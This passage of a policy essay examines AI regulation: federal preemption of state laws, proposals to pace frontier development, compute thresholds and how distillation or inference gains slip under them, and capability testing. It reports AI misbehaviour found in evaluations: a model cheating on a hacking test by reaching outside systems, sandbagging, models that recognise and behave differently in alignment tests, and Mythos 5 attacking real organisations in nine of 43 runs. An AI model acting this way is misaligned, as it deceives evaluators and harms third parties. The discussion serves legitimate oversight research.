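It is hard to decide where development ends. The draft defines development as everything a developer does with a model before deployment, including fine-tuning it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The two American electrical codes meet at a service point that an inspector can find on the wall of a house, but many AI laws apply both before and after deployment. Suppose a state forbids chatbots to discuss methods of suicide with children. If a company can comply by filtering the chatbot's answers, the state is regulating a product,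 and its law would probably survive. If the only reliable method is to retrain the model, the company could argue that the state is regulating development. The law's validity might therefore change as filters improve.

Bullock expects courts to look at what a law does rather than how legislators word it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, and federal law barred states from giving such orders. Bullock concludes that the draft would override much more than the three state laws on frontier models. His list includes Colorado's new law on automated decisions and a Texas law against developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material. Child-safety rules for chatbots might or might not be overridden. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*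 (2026) says only that the wording "could" override several state laws on developers, including the three on frontier models.

Neither federal nor state rules on AI development would cover some harms. The federal duties concern catastrophes, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage. Suppose a fault in training makes a model give dangerous advice about medicines, and ten people die. The harm is far below the federal threshold, but a state that ordered developers to correct such faults before release would be regulating development. The state could still act against clinics that used the model, and the families could sue under general law.

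Smaller companies could fall into the same gap. A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model for clinics is arguably developing a model, so states might not be able to regulate that work, and its revenue may be much too low for the federal duties to apply.

Bullock suggests a "one-to-one" exchange, in which Congress would override only the state laws that its own rules replace. That seems better than the present draft, because every subject would still have a regulator. It would disappoint Londono and others who want a single national rulebook, since developers would still face different state laws on everything else. Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, opposes even a temporary override. He told Roll Call in a statement that the draft would turn the minimum set by today's state laws into "a federal ceiling".

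### Pacing and the charge of regulatory capture

These bills mostly concern how developers manage and disclose risks, but some people in the industry now want the government to influence how fast AI advances. In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call.

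In November, Amodei set out a legislative plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies, and the government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

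The waiting period would give testers a chance to find a model's hidden faults before they spread. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe this danger, in which a faulty model helps to create its successors or monitor the company's own security. The plan would also apply earlier in development than the Senate draft, which would let the government block a release. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have questioned its decision to resume the hacking tests in July, but a power to block releases would not have affected a prototype that the company never planned to sell.

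David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, often by keeping out their competitors. Critics of SB 1047 had made a similar complaint, that only large companies could absorb the costs.

It is reasonable to worry that these rules could favor the leading companies. Anthropic already tests its models extensively, so a legal duty to do so would add little to its costs, while a company trying to catch up might have to hire a new team. Much of the expertise in evaluating frontier models is inside the leading companies, so they could strongly influence the tests. A power to block training could also protect the company in the lead if officials used it just as a rival was about to overtake it.

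But the waiting period would probably hurt the leading companies most. If a company is six months ahead of a competitor that doesn't have to wait, a delay of 60 to 90 days could reduce its lead to three or four months. Google, Meta and OpenAI also all opposed SB 1047, which suggests that big developers don't always welcome such rules. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have more recently supported a slowdown, which could reflect greater worry about the technology, a change in their commercial interests, or both.

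Whether a law based on Amodei's plan would favour Anthropic depends on details that Congress would have to write. A high spending threshold would exempt most startups, though not a well-funded challenger. Evaluators chosen and paid by the government would depend less on the companies they inspect. A right to go to court over a blocked release, which the Senate draft includes, would give some protection to a challenger that suspected officials of favouring its rivals.

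## Training compute: the difficulty of measuring capability

A use-level rule works only if legislators can name the use and somebody can check what happened. Model-level rules should meet a similar standard. A regulator needs to identify dangerous models, preferably before anyone can misuse them, and be able to prove the danger to a developer who disagrees. California, New York and the EU avoid most of this problem by counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model, known as its training compute.

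Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops in 2023, explain the appeal of using training compute as a proxy for capability. For a given type of model, the two correlate strongly. Training compute is also fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. Developers can estimate the figure before training starts, when there is no finished model to test.

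### Counting the operations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training text, each parameter takes part in about six operations. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, help produce the model's prediction, and the other four help work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

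Suppose a developer trains a model with 300 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations

That is nearly three times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but only about a quarter of California's 10²⁶. The EU would presume that the model poses a systemic risk, while California's law on frontier models would not apply to it. If the developer doubled both the parameters and the tokens, the compute would quadruple to 1.08 × 10²⁶, which is over both thresholds.

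The formula is only approximate. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those count. The formula also leaves out later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards success. A 10% error could determine whether California's law covers the larger model. Toner and Fist expect developers to find creative ways of counting compute, much as some Americans split large bank transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit.

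Maldonado argues in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the thresholds have no strong technical basis. The Biden administration chose 10²⁶ operations in 2023, when no model on the market had used that much compute. Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects that this threshold, which was meant for a handful of models, will cover about 30 notable models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

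### How dangerous models can stay below the threshold

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute required falls by two-thirds each year, then in a little over two years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 10²⁵, far below California's threshold.

Distillation is a faster route. A developer trains a small model on a large model's output, and the small model reproduces much of the large model's behaviour. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the compute for the 300-billion-parameter model above. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced this provision with California's wording.

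A model can also become more capable after training ends. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call such improvements "non-model gains" and divide the present ones into inference, systems and asset gains. (Nine of the 11 authors work for Google DeepMind. Some of their proposals would move responsibility from model developers to other companies, though another would put duties on cloud providers, and Google is one of those too.)

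Inference gains come from spending more compute when the model is in use. Suppose a model can exploit a certain security flaw in only one attempt out of 100. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%.

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, because it doesn't involve adjusting the parameters. If each attempt uses 10,000 tokens, the 300-billion-parameter model needs 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations for all 300 attempts, about one fifteen-millionth of its training compute. Making many attempts works well for hacking, because the attacker can run each exploit to see whether it succeeds, but less well for biology, where each check might take weeks in a laboratory.

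Goemans and colleagues report that a method combining many attempts let a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters match OpenAI's larger o3-mini on benchmarks. They also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons at length. Those figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show how large the gap in the law could be. None of the threshold rules that Ansari reviews imposes a duty based on the compute used to run a model.

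Systems gains come from the software around the model, often called a scaffold, which gives the model tools and organises its work on long tasks. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and in 2024 became the first such agent to find a security flaw that the software's makers didn't know about. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code for cyber espionage. Scaffolds are cheap compared with training, and once somebody publishes a design, anyone can copy it.

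Asset gains come from resources the developer doesn't have, such as a government's list of undisclosed software flaws or its data on enhanced pathogens. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute. At that rate, a model trained with 10²³ operations could match one trained with 10²⁶ in one field. But few organisations hold such assets, and outsiders can't easily estimate the gains.

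One objection is that the underlying model still limits what non-model gains, such as extra inference, can achieve. Big Sleep and many other well-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, and extra inference did little for earlier models. Goemans and colleagues agree that the model matters but reply that non-model gains let more people reach a dangerous level of capability, even if they don't raise the maximum. Both points seem right. Training compute is still a reasonable way to find the models most likely to be dangerous, but training compute below the threshold is poor evidence that a model is safe.

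### Testing capability directly

The alternative is to test what a model can do. Evaluators might ask it to break into a practice network or troubleshoot a laboratory procedure, and a law could then impose duties above a certain score. The score would depend on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into getting the model's best performance. In the earlier example, an evaluator who allowed ten attempts would see at least one success only about 10% of the time, while an attacker with 300 attempts would nearly always succeed.

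No evaluator can try everything the public will. Goemans and colleagues report that developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, which is easier to answer than what the model can do at best. They also suggest testing again after release, when users discover new techniques. A law based on a single test before release would miss any gains from those techniques.

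Scores can also be too high. UK AISI monitors its capability tests for cheating, which can make a model look more skilled than it is. In one hacking test, a setup error had made the task impossible. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's test systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises the institute's 2025 findings that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but that there was not yet evidence that they did so spontaneously. Newer models may behave differently.

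### Models that recognise tests

Evaluators also run alignment evaluations, which test how a model tends to behave, for example whether it obeys restrictions when nobody seems to be watching. The results are harder to trust if the model suspects it is being tested. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

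The figure means that evaluators can seldom assume that this model takes their scenario to be real. It doesn't show that the model was certain, that it behaved better because of its suspicion, or that it hid any ability in capability tests. If the model often suspects a test during ordinary work, it might behave much the same in both settings, so evaluators also need to know how often that happens.

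Models from more than one company have this problem. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Several studies have looked at whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. During its behavioural audits, Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal states and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a regulator wouldn't know which way to correct the results.

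*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but describing what the test measured changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions.

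A small experiment seems to point the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them the task was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, since it comes from a couple of days' work on one task. It may also be compatible with the OpenAI study, because the added line described what the benchmark measured as well as identifying the task as a test.

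If a model behaves differently depending on what a test appears to measure, the test can overstate or understate its capability. This is a reason not to base a developer's legal duties on a single behavioural test. Training compute is a much cruder measure, but the model's behaviour during testing can't change it.

The timing of tests matters too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so tests on the final version of a model could not have caught them. It recommends that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, but the dates of the break-in support its argument about timing.

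### Is safety a property of the model?

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that even evaluators who could measure a model's capabilities exactly couldn't tell whether the model was safe, because safety depends on where and how people use it.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a work deadline. The harmful part is the web page or file, which the model writing the email has no access to. To prevent a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. Similarly, someone can create disinformation by asking a model for an accurate summary of real news stories and then adding misleading context.

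Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to be outside the model. For example, email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They also think companies that host models can find misuse more easily by reviewing an account's whole history, which may contain hundreds of requests, than by having the model judge each request as it arrives.

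This is a convincing argument against requiring developers to make misuse impossible, but a much weaker one against requiring them to measure capability. Telling whether a request to find software flaws comes from a defender or a thief requires context, but how much the thief gains depends on the model. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend testing models for new offensive abilities, to give defenders early warning. They want third parties to lead these tests because developers have an incentive not to find such abilities. In 2024 they judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. That judgment is hard to defend now that open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking by only months.

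Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, extend the argument to the design of laws. They argue by analogy that a large pickup truck driven carefully at 10 mph is less dangerous than a small Fiat driven by a teenager at 90, and that both drivers must obey the same speed limit. They would judge an AI system mainly by its purpose and by whether its training data suit that purpose. For instance, a model trained on records from North American hospitals may do badly in a rural African clinic. This is good advice for medical AI, but knowing where the training data came from would help little with a model that can break into a hospital's network. Traffic law also takes the vehicle into account, since many countries require a special licence for the heaviest lorries.

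The argument from context is weaker still when a model causes harm that nobody asked for. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their essay mainly to misuse and say that their reasoning applies less strongly to other failures. In a phishing case, the user hides a harmful purpose from the model, but no user had such a purpose when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

A July 2026 test by UK AISI provides better evidence because investigators later repeated it under controlled conditions. The institute asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. It deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

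*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the investigators asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so a lack of information can't fully explain those attacks.

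The setting also mattered, since a model without internet access could not have reached anyone outside. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but the investigators found the problem particularly prominent in Mythos 5. If two models behave differently in the same setting, the difference comes from the models, and their developers are best placed to correct it. Product builders can limit the damage by restricting what a model can reach.

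*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety work. Downstream safety assesses a system in its setting, such as a self-driving car on particular roads at particular speeds. Upstream safety addresses dangers that aren't specific to one application, including a model's ability to evade human control. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a 2024 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, similarly concludes that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings.

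### Moving the threshold or replacing it

Legislators could update the compute threshold regularly. The European Commission can already amend the EU's threshold to reflect more efficient algorithms and hardware, while Maldonado notes that California's law requires only a yearly reassessment.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. It should rise as developers use more compute if the aim is to cover the few most advanced models, but fall as algorithms improve if the aim is to cover every model above a fixed level of danger. Toner and Fist distinguish these two meanings of "frontier" and think the first is more feasible, because it concentrates on the models that governments understand least. But a model that can help make a biological weapon is still dangerous after a better one comes out. A rising threshold would eventually release that model's developer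 from its duties, while a falling one would cover more companies each year, including many with harmless models.

Maldonado would have the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. This would target the risk more accurately, but it would depend on the same imperfect tests. The EU compromises by having its threshold create only a presumption, which a developer can try to rebut by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. This helps with harmless models above the threshold but does not address dangerous models below it.

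Compute is probably most useful for deciding which models to examine first. Toner and Fist would combine it with other criteria, such as test results or the number of users. Frazier and Reddie also accept it as a trigger for closer scrutiny, and Ansari accepts it as a "pre-screen". A regulator would then need another way to select smaller models for examination, for example when a test or an incident reveals a dangerous capability.

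### Rules for systems, agents and cloud providers

Other proposals apply after training, when capability gains can come from outside the model itself. Goemans and colleagues would keep model-level rules and add duties for companies whose products make a model much more dangerous, such as a hacking agent far more capable than the model inside it. These companies would test their own systems, using information from the model's developer. Most products built on frontier models add little capability and would be exempt, but a regulator would have to find the few exceptions among a very large number of products. Goemans and colleagues also support entity-based rules, partly because these can require a company to review new scaffolds and longer reasoning, but they note that such rules are poorly suited to open-weight models.

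Rules for agents would cover what people delegate to AI and how agents interact. They could restrict which systems an agent may access and require each agent to have an identifier, so that investigators can trace its actions. Regulators could also require developers to test many agents together, since groups can collude or fail to coordinate in ways that testing a single model would not reveal.

Cloud providers could verify customers' identities and watch for dangerous requests or unusual bursts of computing. Any one of these signals would produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider has a million customers and 100 of them are planning attacks. A filter that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would identify 90 attackers and about 10,000 innocent customers. Also requiring a second, independent signal with the same accuracy would reduce this to 81 attackers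 and about 100 innocent customers, few enough for people to investigate. In practice the signals wouldn't be fully independent, because a legitimate security firm might trigger both, so the provider would also need to know who its customers are.

Such monitoring raises serious privacy problems. Goemans and colleagues doubt that it would be legally and commercially viable at the scale required, especially for customers who rent hardware and run their own models.

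Ansari's assessment examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI in use and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial service, though this doesn't mean the technology is reliable enough for a regulator. None of the 20 is adequate against a company or agency that runs a model, has a state's resources and wants to evade control. The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 and gave five of them the same rating.

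Ansari rated the tools as major commercial providers use them, which leaves a gap for open-weight models that people run themselves. Goemans and colleagues recommend making society more resilient to risks that get past every layer, for example by screening DNA orders, which doesn't require measuring any model.
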